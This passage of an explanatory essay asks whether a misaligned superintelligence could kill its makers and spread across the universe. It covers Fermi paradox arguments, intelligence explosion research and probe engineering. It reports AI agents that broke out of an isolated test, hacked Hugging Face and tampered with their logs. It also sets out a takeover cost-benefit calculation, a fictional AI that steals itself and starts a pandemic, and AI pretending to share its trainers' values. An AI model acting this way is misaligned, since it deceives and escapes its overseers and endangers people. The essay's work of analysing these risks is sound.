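# Could a runaway AI end all thinking biological life in the universe?

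## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

The claim that a runaway AI could end all thinking biological life in the universe goes well beyond the familiar warning about human extinction. In its best-known form, it holds that an accident on one planet could destroy every species anywhere that can reason at about the human level or above, along with species that have not evolved yet. The idea draws on research into self-improving machines and on astronomers' attempts to explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, two lines of work that developed mostly separately.

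### The terms

A technological singularity is a point at which AI improves itself so fast that its makers can no longer predict or direct events. People also use the word more loosely. Smithsonian magazine's *Reaching the Singularity May be Humanity's Greatest and Last Accomplishment* reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it to mean the time when computers overtake the human brain, which he expected around 2045. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". But the Axios article also notes that people at the AI companies still choose the research goals and check the results. The stricter definition therefore does not yet fit.

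Researchers more often use the term "intelligence explosion" than "singularity". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes years of AI progress happening in months or less. AI systems take over AI research, with many copies working in parallel, and help build better successors, which then do the same. Taken literally, a "singularity" would mean growth that becomes infinite at a finite date T, like the curve 1/(T − t). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds such growth harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. The claim about the universe requires AI to progress too fast for people to control, but it does not require infinite growth.

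A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers want. A misaligned superintelligence could be lethal without being hostile. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests that a superintelligence focused on efficient computation might regard living things as a nuisance because they need energy and space.

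The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" (retold in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018). In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The first seven are a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step, and the ninth is the expansion. Since nobody seems to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for the step or steps that almost nothing gets past.

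### Berezin's "first in, last out" argument

The physicist Berezin (2018) made an all-consuming AI central to his discussion of this puzzle in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, but only as an example. When ScienceAlert covered the idea, it noted that the paper was a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed.

He first defines life without regard to what it is made of. From a standard list of seven traits, he keeps only growth and reproduction, which he treats as one, because they drive life to spread beyond the place where it began. Rogue AIs count as life under this definition, and so would a planet-sized mind. He says a civilisation that stops growing may still be alive and deserve moral treatment, but it has no bearing on the paradox.

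The claim also depends on speed. Berezin cites Isaac Asimov's calculation that humanity, at the growth rate of Asimov's day, would need the entire observable universe within 4,200 years. Because nothing can travel faster than light, expansion would take at least 100,000 years to cover the galaxy and 500 million to cover the local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. But 100,000 years is far less than the 3.5 billion that intelligent life took to evolve on Earth, so whoever starts first in a galaxy could finish long before a second intelligent species evolves.

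Berezin then proposes that the first life to achieve interstellar travel necessarily eradicates all competition as it feeds its own growth. He compares it to a construction crew that flattens an anthill, not out of malice but because it has no reason to protect it. Even if the travellers took care to spare other life, their self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on) might still destroy it. One careless actor is enough, and Berezin suggests it could be an AI: "One rogue AI can potentially populate the entire supercluster with copies of itself". He dismisses the question of why it would do so, on the ground that it could. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because showing that an AI could do this doesn't show how likely it is to do it.

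Finally, he asks why Earth is still intact. He attributes this to an observer selection effect, meaning that observers can only find themselves in places where observers exist. If an earlier arrival had consumed a species' world, that species would not be around to ask the question. He concludes that humanity is probably first and will probably be the last to leave, having destroyed the rest. He calls this future worse than extinction and says he hopes he is wrong.

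The argument depends on two probabilities. Parameter A is the probability that life within some range of Earth becomes detectable from space. Parameter B is the probability that several kinds of life that arose independently meet while expanding. Berezin takes A to be zero or very close to it. He argues that A and B have "a similar order of magnitude" because almost identical processes determine them, and he acknowledges that his hypothesis relies on this.

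It is his weakest assumption. Two probabilities can depend on the same causes and still differ enormously. Suppose that expanding civilisations arise independently of one another, with an expected number λ in some region. Then:

- the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), or about λ when λ is small;
- the chance of at least two, without which no meeting can happen, is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ), or about λ²/2.

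If λ is 0.01, the first chance is about 1 in 100 and the second about 1 in 20,000. Timing widens the gap. Suppose two civilisations in one galaxy set out at random times within a span of five billion years, and filling the galaxy takes Berezin's figure of 100,000 years. The chance that the second sets out before the first has finished is then about 1 in 25,000. For a supercluster that takes 500 million years to fill, the chance is nearly one in five. No single rule connects A to B. Berezin also has to assume there is no late filter, meaning a disaster that strikes civilisations after they become detectable and before they spread.

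A small B helps his argument in one respect, because expanders that rarely overlap will rarely stop each other. But a small A hurts it more. If almost no one else ever arises within range, the first expander has no one to eradicate, and the sky would be just as silent without any killing.

Berezin's second paper, *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019), drops the appeal to observer selection and argues that civilisations cannot grow without limit. In Berezin's argument, competition concentrates a civilisation's resources under one agent's control, defence favours packing them into a single sphere, and the mass eventually collapses into a black hole. If this were right, it would undercut the earlier picture of unbounded expansion. However, the proof covers only civilisations of more than one agent and leaves open whether a single agent could grow to cosmic size. An AI that acted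 as one agent might fall outside the proof, although Berezin also counts self-replicating probes as agents.

### Three meanings of "the universe"

Berezin is inconsistent about scale. He writes of life spreading through the galaxy and a rogue AI spreading across a supercluster, but he sets out to explain the absence of aliens from the observable universe. A claim about all life in the universe needs to define more clearly the region it covers.

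The reachable universe is the region that anything leaving now could ever reach, travelling at up to the speed of light. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies far enough away recede too fast for any traveller to catch. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Both figures are comoving distances, which factor out the expansion of space, so the distance between two galaxies stays the same as expansion carries them apart.

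Astronomers can see places that nobody from Earth could ever visit. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains this using two horizons. The particle horizon marks how far away we can currently see, and the event horizon marks how far light leaving now could ever travel. If a galaxy lies inside the first but outside the second, we see it by light it gave off long ago, but we will never see it as it is today, and an AI leaving Earth could never reach it.

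The whole universe extends beyond both regions. Ord reports that it may be finite or infinite, and that even if it is finite, it is probably much larger than the part we can see. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin consider the infinite case in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. In the cosmology they adopt, every history with a probability above zero happens in infinitely many separate regions, so if thinking life has any chance of surviving, it survives in infinitely many of them. No single AI could end it everywhere, and no number of AIs could do so unless survival were impossible.

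Treating the reachable universe as the whole universe is therefore a serious mistake, and an easy one to make. Ord complains that many discussions confuse the different limits. For an AI that starts on Earth, the strongest version of the claim that physics allows is that it could end all thinking biological life in the reachable universe.

### Three routes and their conditions

The one-AI route is the version in which a single expanding AI reaches and destroys every other civilisation. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this danger seriously enough to propose a radio warning. It holds that an unaligned superintelligence would probably spread as quickly as possible, and that malicious signals would carry it faster than ships. For such an AI to end all thinking biological life within its reach, six things must be true:

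1. A civilisation builds a misaligned superintelligence.
2. The AI kills its makers, or displaces them so completely that they die out.
3. It expands from star to star and takes the resources it finds.
4. Other civilisations, or worlds where they would later evolve, lie within its reach.
5. They cannot stop it.
6. They do not survive contact.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first condition, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, if each of six conditions had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chain would have about a 26 per cent chance. A series of individually plausible steps can therefore lead to an improbable conclusion. The second condition is easy to overlook. An obedient AI whose makers sent it to seize everything might exterminate every alien species but leave its makers alive, so the claim would not hold.

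On the many-AIs route, expanding AIs from several civilisations fill the space between them. Hanson expected an established expansion to overpower any less developed life in its way and to stop only when it met another that was similarly advanced. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled such meetings, with each expansion limiting the other and a boundary forming where they meet. This route doesn't require any single AI to reach everyone or defeat its rivals, but it does require that the first three conditions be met many times and that no biological civilisation hold a territory of its own.

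The own-AI route doesn't need the last four conditions, because each civilisation is killed by the AI it builds and nothing has to cross interstellar space. Garrett proposes this as the Great Filter. He argues that AI develops faster than the ability to settle other planets, so civilisations meet the danger while they still have only one home, and their detectable lifetime L is perhaps 100 to 200 years. This route allows no exceptions, however. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes the point about self-destruction in general. If 99 per cent of civilisations annihilated themselves, 10,000 out of a million would still remain, so self-destruction would do little to explain the silence.

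| Condition | One AI | Many AIs | Own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence is built | Once | In many places | By every civilisation |
| It kills or displaces its makers | Yes | Yes, in each case | Yes, in each case |
| It expands | Yes | Yes, in many cases | Not needed |
| Others lie within reach | All within reach of one AI | Each within reach of some AI | Not needed |
| Others cannot stop it | Nobody can | Only other AIs can | Not needed |
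| Others do not survive contact | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

A further difficulty is that Garrett's own estimate implies a galaxy where thinking life keeps arising as older civilisations die. With optimistic values for the other terms of the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, he gets N ≈ 0.01 × L, where N is that number and L is a civilisation's lifetime in years. If L is 100 to 200, one or two civilisations are transmitting at any given moment. To end thinking life for good, an AI would have to stop new thinking species from evolving on other worlds, which it cannot do if it never leaves its own.

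The AI also might not stay where it was built. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues in reply to Garrett that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. Garrett allows that a war fought with AI weapons could destroy both the machines and their makers, leaving neither to send probes. If the AI outlives its makers and spreads, the own-AI route becomes one of the other two routes.

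Most current warnings about AI concern only the first two conditions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying in September 2026 that "most people could die". GovAI warns of superintelligent systems that permanently escape human control and marginalise humanity. Both warnings could be right without any other civilisation being affected, so evidence for human extinction does not prove the wider claim. Cosmos, a science magazine, skipped the intervening steps when it summed up Berezin's paper as saying that humans are "about to wipe it all out". Garrett comes close to the same mistake in his closing line, where he writes that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may depend on regulating AI on Earth.

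The claim would be true if humanity were the only thinking life in the universe and an AI caused our extinction. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds it not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, human extinction would end all the thinking life that now exists in that region. Thinking life might still evolve later, on Earth or elsewhere, if the AI let it.

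## Would an AI kill its makers and then keep expanding?

The one-AI and many-AIs routes both begin with an AI that surpasses its makers, kills or displaces them, and then leaves for other stars. Researchers can now roughly measure how much AI speeds up AI research. They have arguments and opinion surveys about whether an AI would kill its makers, but little besides reasoning about what a rational machine would do to judge whether it would then leave.

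### Is a self-accelerating AI likely?

AI systems already do a large part of the work of building AI. GovAI's paper on the intelligence explosion collects what AI companies report about themselves. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. They completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. The paper also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

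Writing most of the code does not by itself make progress accelerate. Better AI has to speed up the next improvement, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the computing power that it takes to train an AI to a given level. Hold the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed, and suppose that a 1 per cent rise in A raises the speed at which A improves by e per cent. Then:

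- if e is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fizzles out;
- if e equals 1, A grows at a steady exponential rate;
- if e is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which the authors call self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose A doubles. If e is 0.5, improvements arrive about 1.41 times as fast, but A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate falls by about 29 per cent. If e is 1.5, improvements arrive about 2.83 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by about 41 per cent.

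In the basic model, e is the sum of two effects. One is the effect of existing knowledge on further discovery, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors because good ideas get harder to find. The other is the AI loop, in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these two links, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. For example, a much more capable AI will hardly speed up research if every experiment has to wait for chips.

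Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that the loop produces self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, so they conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, though that figure has been rising and could cross the threshold soon. I would not be surprised if these estimates were revised substantially, since published estimates of how fast the whole development process gains efficiency range from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

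GovAI reaches the same conclusion about the present but also asks what would happen if AI did all the research. The answer depends on r, the percentage by which efficiency grows for each 1 per cent growth in research effort. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This is consistent with the estimate of three-fifths, because today's AI does only part of the research, so only part of each gain feeds back into it. Under full automation, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

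"Nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. From the limited data, it appears that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. They also expect "growth spurts" that stall. For example, suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency then only doubles, however good the AI is at that stage.

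Time also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but it's unclear by how much.

A small direct test is another reason for caution. The Decoder reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave six models the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. The AI agents started from a highly optimised version, had a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. This was only one task, and people had already found the easy gains.

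AI research might accelerate without an AI's other abilities keeping up, which is the most important complication for the fate of other worlds. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter in the wider economy. A computer can test a faster algorithm in minutes, while biology and manufacturing give slower and noisier feedback. An AI could therefore improve rapidly at designing AI and remain mediocre at running a chip factory, let alone building starships.

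Self-sustaining acceleration is thus a serious possibility within years, though the evidence suggests it hasn't begun yet. GovAI cites some tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The wider claim doesn't strictly require such acceleration, because steady progress could also lead to a superintelligence. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice that an AI has the wrong goals.

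### Would it kill its makers?

The classic argument that an AI would kill its makers and keep expanding comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. He then argues that agents with very different goals would have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would therefore have reason to kill people, because they could switch it off and they use land and energy that could go into paperclips.

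Grace (2022) illustrates the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before disputing it. One agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would suit both, but if energy is scarce, each still has a reason to take it from the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the argument to today's methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review for Lawfare, lays out their reasoning. Engineers create an AI by running an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell what its goals are by inspecting the result. Training for success also produces behaviour that looks like wanting to succeed, much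 as a chess program defends its queen without feeling anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training does not reliably determine which goals a system ends up with. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence could likewise end up with strange goals that people do not help it achieve. In a fight, it would think faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology nobody has foreseen. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes to take more of the universe. In this version, an AI kills its makers and keeps expanding for the same reason, which is that it seeks resources without any natural limit.

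The main dispute is whether real AI systems would have such a drive. The instrumental convergence argument is strongest for a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whatever action scores highest on one fixed scale. Grace points out that no physical system fully fits this description, because the calculations are intractable. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable in roughly the way an employee would. They plan and forecast but never consider seizing the planet, because their designers didn't build them to behave that way. Customers may well prefer such systems, for the same reason employers like staff who follow rules.

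Events since 2022 have weakened this objection somewhat. Companies now build agents that pursue tasks with little supervision, and some have gone well beyond their instructions. GovAI describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents sought resources and tried to hide their actions to complete a task, which is still far from having a lasting goal that would be easier to achieve in a world without people.

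The time span and size of the goal matter as much as its content. Grace observes that a player who cares only about winning the current chess game has no reason to spend it accumulating resources for better chess. She adds that taking over the universe would take extreme effort and resources, so it is not worth considering for most goals. For example, she says she would like some good romance, but taking over the universe isn't the best way to get it.

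The two sides disagree about how much more an AI could gain from a takeover than from cooperation. Suppose an AI achieves an amount s of its goal by cooperating with people, an amount g if it tries to take over and succeeds, and nothing if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is p, an AI that maximises the expected result should try only if p × g is greater than s. If cooperation already delivers 90 per cent of what a takeover could, the AI needs more than a 90 per cent chance of success. But if its goal is to own as much computing power as possible, cooperation might deliver one unit and a takeover a billion, so a chance of slightly more than one in a billion would be enough. The argument that an AI would exterminate people therefore depends heavily on it having goals that can never be fully met, and nobody has shown how often training would produce such goals.

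Grace also doubts that an AI's goals would end up far from human ones. When AI learns what faces look like, it rarely leaves off the nose, so she argues that it might learn human values about as well. She acknowledges, however, that a system could understand its situation and pretend to share its trainers' values until it is free to act on others, in which case its values could be arbitrarily far from theirs. Kraus makes a related point against the evolution analogy. AI developers can pause training to run tests and change course, which no one did with natural selection.

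An AI that tried to kill its makers might not succeed. Grace argues that humans dominate the Earth mainly because they pool knowledge across generations, and that one very clever individual adds little. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. This is a good argument against scenarios with a single genius machine, but it is weaker if millions of copies work together, since they would form something like a society of their own.

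Kraus also points to practical obstacles. Cheaper AI models could monitor a powerful one, laboratories could tighten security, and billions of other capable agents might resist any one that tried to take control. He finds it implausible that Sable could rise without any real safety testing and without anyone suspecting an AI of starting the plague. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that can, and that people get no second attempt. Kraus objects that they never show that such a sharp break will happen. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

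Experts disagree about how great the danger is. Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Paul Christiano, in the warning Semafor reported, spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Grace thinks the danger is a reasonable concern but sees no case for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

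In 2023, Grace led the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and journals. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 per cent. A separate group estimated the chance of this happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first and so cannot be more probable, which means the wording alone can shift the answer by a factor of two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI gave a 3 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent.

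These figures are a useful record of opinion but a poor measure of risk. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and both exercises predate the systems that now do much of AI research. The survey also combines extinction with disempowerment. The difference matters a great deal here, because humans who had lost all their power but survived on a reserve would still be thinking biological life.

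### Would it go on to the stars?

An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably soon stop running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that data centres run on electricity from power plants that people operate and repair. The specialised chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers around the world. An AI that killed its makers before it could run power plants and produce chips without them would not go on to expand.

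A patient AI could wait and learn the skills first, but people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would detect it lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or coerce the workers it needs, though it would need a great many of them. One reader replied that the post overstates the difficulties because it contains no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's position. That seems fair, and the argument shows that an AI would be delayed more than it shows that an AI would be stopped. To outlive its makers for long, an AI would need robots, mines, power stations and chip factories that run without people, so a surviving AI would already have much of what it needs to start building in space.

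The most obvious reason for an AI to keep expanding is to get more resources. The instrumental argument applies beyond Earth too, since an AI with an insatiable goal could use the energy of a second star as well as the first. Another reason is safety, because anything that exists in only one planetary system can be lost in one disaster.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that a rational AI might nevertheless choose not to expand. His article, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* summarises it, begins with civilisations so complex that they delegate major decisions to AI. If people want to settle the galaxy mostly for prestige or romance, a rational adviser would advise against it. This could explain why a surviving civilisation does not build an empire, but it applies less well to an AI that has killed its makers, since such an AI may not have been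 weighing their motives at all. Whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goal, and Popov's argument counts against expansion only for some goals.

Sergey Ivliev makes that reply in his *Quiet Expansion Filter* paper and also argues that even an AI with no interest in empire could want backups of itself and its knowledge, instruments near other planets, and options whose value it cannot yet foresee. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes the result as expansion by risk management. Ivliev's condition for it is pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on surviving, and c is the share of its energy budget that sending backups would use.

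Launching interstellar probes seems to take a tiny share of an advanced civilisation's energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which is what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in roughly nine hours. Ivliev imagines one launch a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star system within about 100 light years. For a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, one probe a year would carry about one part in seven billion of its annual energy use. This leaves out the energy needed to build the probes, the energy lost in accelerating them and the energy needed to slow them down on arrival. Even if those raised the total a thousandfold, it would be only about one part in seven million.

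The condition is too generous because a backup is worth pV only if it removes the whole risk, and a probe that fails to rebuild anything removes none of it. The condition should instead compare c with V times the reduction in risk. Because c is so low, Ivliev's conclusion probably still holds, provided the probes work at all.

Safety can also be a reason to stay. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-replicating probes without restraints could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy. An AI would risk losing control of its copies, as its makers lost control of it. An order to stop would take a century to reach a copy 100 light years away, and by then the copy might have developed its own goals. Ivliev expects the AI to still expand, but cautiously, with limited replication, local audits and built-in conditions for shutting down. Another proposal is the transcension hypothesis,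 in which advanced civilisations turn inward to ever denser computing. Ivliev answers that an AI could do this and still send a few probes.

However, Ivliev defends a more restrained expansion than the claim about the universe requires. His probes are few and small, use little local material and avoid living worlds. Some carry genomes and embryos to preserve life. An AI of this kind could spread across the galaxy without taking most of the resources it finds, and an AI that had exterminated its makers would have no obvious interest in the embryos. His reply to Popov makes it more likely that an AI would leave home, but not that it would be lethal elsewhere.

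Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, gives a different explanation for an empty galaxy. He expects humanity to die out because people have too few children. If fertility settles at about 1.35 births per woman, his model leaves about 10,000 people around the year 3000. Machines would take over more and more work in the meantime, but only as tools, and they would stop once there was nobody left to use them. He argues that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonising the galaxy, and we see no sign of this.

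That inference is weak, because the sky would look the same if no other civilisation had ever built such machines. Expansion also doesn't obviously require consciousness, since a probe that can mine, build and launch would spread whether or not it had any experiences. Dougan's argument is stronger for ordinary automation, because a system that acts only on human instructions and relies on people for repairs would wind down once they were gone. It is an open question whether a superintelligence would be that kind of system.

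Expansion is more likely if many civilisations build AI. Suppose that each AI independently has a 5 per cent chance of spreading. Among 100 of them, the chance that at least one spreads is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, and a single AI that spreads could eventually occupy far more space than all those that stay. This is why Ivliev considers it a strong assumption that every AI would refuse to expand. But the calculation assumes that the AIs decide independently. If Popov were right that sound reasoning leads every AI to the same decision, 100 AIs would make expansion little more likely than one would. If the claim concerns only an AI built on Earth, the chance in this example is 5 per cent.

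### Separate conditions, separate probabilities

Killing the makers and expanding can each happen without the other, as the scenarios above show.

| | The AI expands | The AI does not expand |
|---|---|---|
| **It kills its makers** | Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story | An AI that strikes before it can maintain its own chips and power |
| **Its makers survive** | Ivliev's quiet backups, or an obedient AI that its owners send out | Popov's rational adviser, or Grace's Walmart manager |

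The chance that a superintelligence would both kill its makers and expand can't be worked out from the separate chances of each event alone. If it has a 10 per cent chance of killing its makers and a 50 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that it does both could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. It would be zero if AIs expanded only when their makers survived, 5 per cent if the two events were independent, and 10 per cent if every AI that killed its makers also expanded.

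Killing its makers and continuing to expand are unlikely to be independent outcomes for an AI. A limitless appetite for resources would make both more likely, and an AI that can run an industrial economy without people has already solved many of the problems of working in space. But an AI that attacked too early would kill its makers and leave itself without the means to expand. To estimate the probability of the whole chain of conditions, we need the probability that an AI expands and takes what it finds, given that it has already killed its makers. Surveys of extinction risk don't provide this because they only cover the fate of humanity.

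## How much of the universe an expanding AI could reach

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills its makers and starts sending out spacecraft. How much life it could threaten depends partly on whether it can build machines that survive the journey and copy themselves on arrival, and on how many galaxies the expansion of space leaves within range. Nobody has tested the engineering, but cosmologists can calculate the maximum range to within a few per cent if they are right about how the universe will expand.

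### Probes that copy themselves

The owner of a self-replicating probe doesn't have to build a spacecraft for every star. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea in the scientific literature to a 1974 paper by Arbib on what advances in AI meant for contact with aliens. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a design, which Freitas thought would need only about a tenfold improvement in human space and manufacturing technology.

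Centauri Dreams' *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005) describes the design as a huge fusion-powered ship, built in orbit around Jupiter and fuelled with helium-3 from the planet's atmosphere. The ship carries a "seed" factory of about 443 tons, according to the encyclopedia article *Self-replicating spacecraft*. At its destination, the factory first copies itself to increase its manufacturing capacity, then builds new probes. Freitas gave about 1,000 years per generation in a draft of his paper, while Centauri Dreams gives 500 years for each new probe.

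If the copying time is 500 years, probes travel at 10 per cent of light speed, and target stars are 10 light years apart, each new probe flies for 100 years and then sets up a factory. The number of factories therefore at least doubles every 600 years. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. Starting from one factory, 38 doublings would produce enough factories for every star (2³⁸ is about 275 billion) and would take 22,800 years.

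No real expansion could go that fast, because a probe at this speed needs a million years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years even without stopping. Doubling produces enough probes, so the limit is how quickly they can travel. In this example the frontier advances 10 light years every 600 years, so it crosses the galaxy in 6 million years, or 0.06 per cent of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years. Even if each copy took 5,000 years, the crossing would take 51 million years, or about half of 1 per cent of the galaxy's age.

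*Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) finds that self-reproducing probes beat single-use ones for searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to distances of more than 100 light years. An AI that wanted only a few backups nearby could manage with single-use probes, but it would need self-reproducing ones to spread through the whole galaxy.

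### From one star to billions of galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation could launch missions to every reachable galaxy from a single planetary system, whereas most early work on galactic settlement imagined travellers hopping from star to star. A longer trip mostly means more coasting between speeding up and slowing down, so a distant galaxy is not much harder to reach than a near one. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-replication, and to automate any task they can perform.

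The energy for the launch comes from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors that captures most of a star's light. A solar array of one square kilometre powers the first mining. Machines throw the material into orbit and turn it into collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. They assume that a third of the captured energy reaches the mining machines in usable form, that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. A complete swarm would also block most of the sunlight on its way to Earth, so an AI that built one around the Sun could kill any people still alive on Earth.

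Fixed launchers then fire the probes. The launchers could be coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a series of magnets, or lasers that push on the probe from behind. A probe launched this way doesn't have to carry fuel to speed up, as a rocket would. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the launch energy goes into the probe's motion.

Slowing down is harder, since the target galaxy has no launcher to catch the probe. The probe must carry a rocket, and the mass it needs at the start rises steeply with the speed it has to lose:

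m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here m₀ is the mass of the probe before braking, m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed to lose, c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. For a nuclear fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 4 per cent of light speed. To slow a 30-gram replicator from half of light speed, such a rocket must weigh about 31 tonnes, a million times its payload. From 80 per cent of light speed, it must weigh 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use nuclear fusion for probes at 80 per cent of light speed and antimatter for those at 99 per cent.

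Dust would destroy some of the probes. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If a probe with cross-section A travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the sender has to launch e^(dAρ) probes for one to arrive on average. For the most distant galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate about 31 probes at this speed and allow for 40. At the two lower speeds they allow for two.

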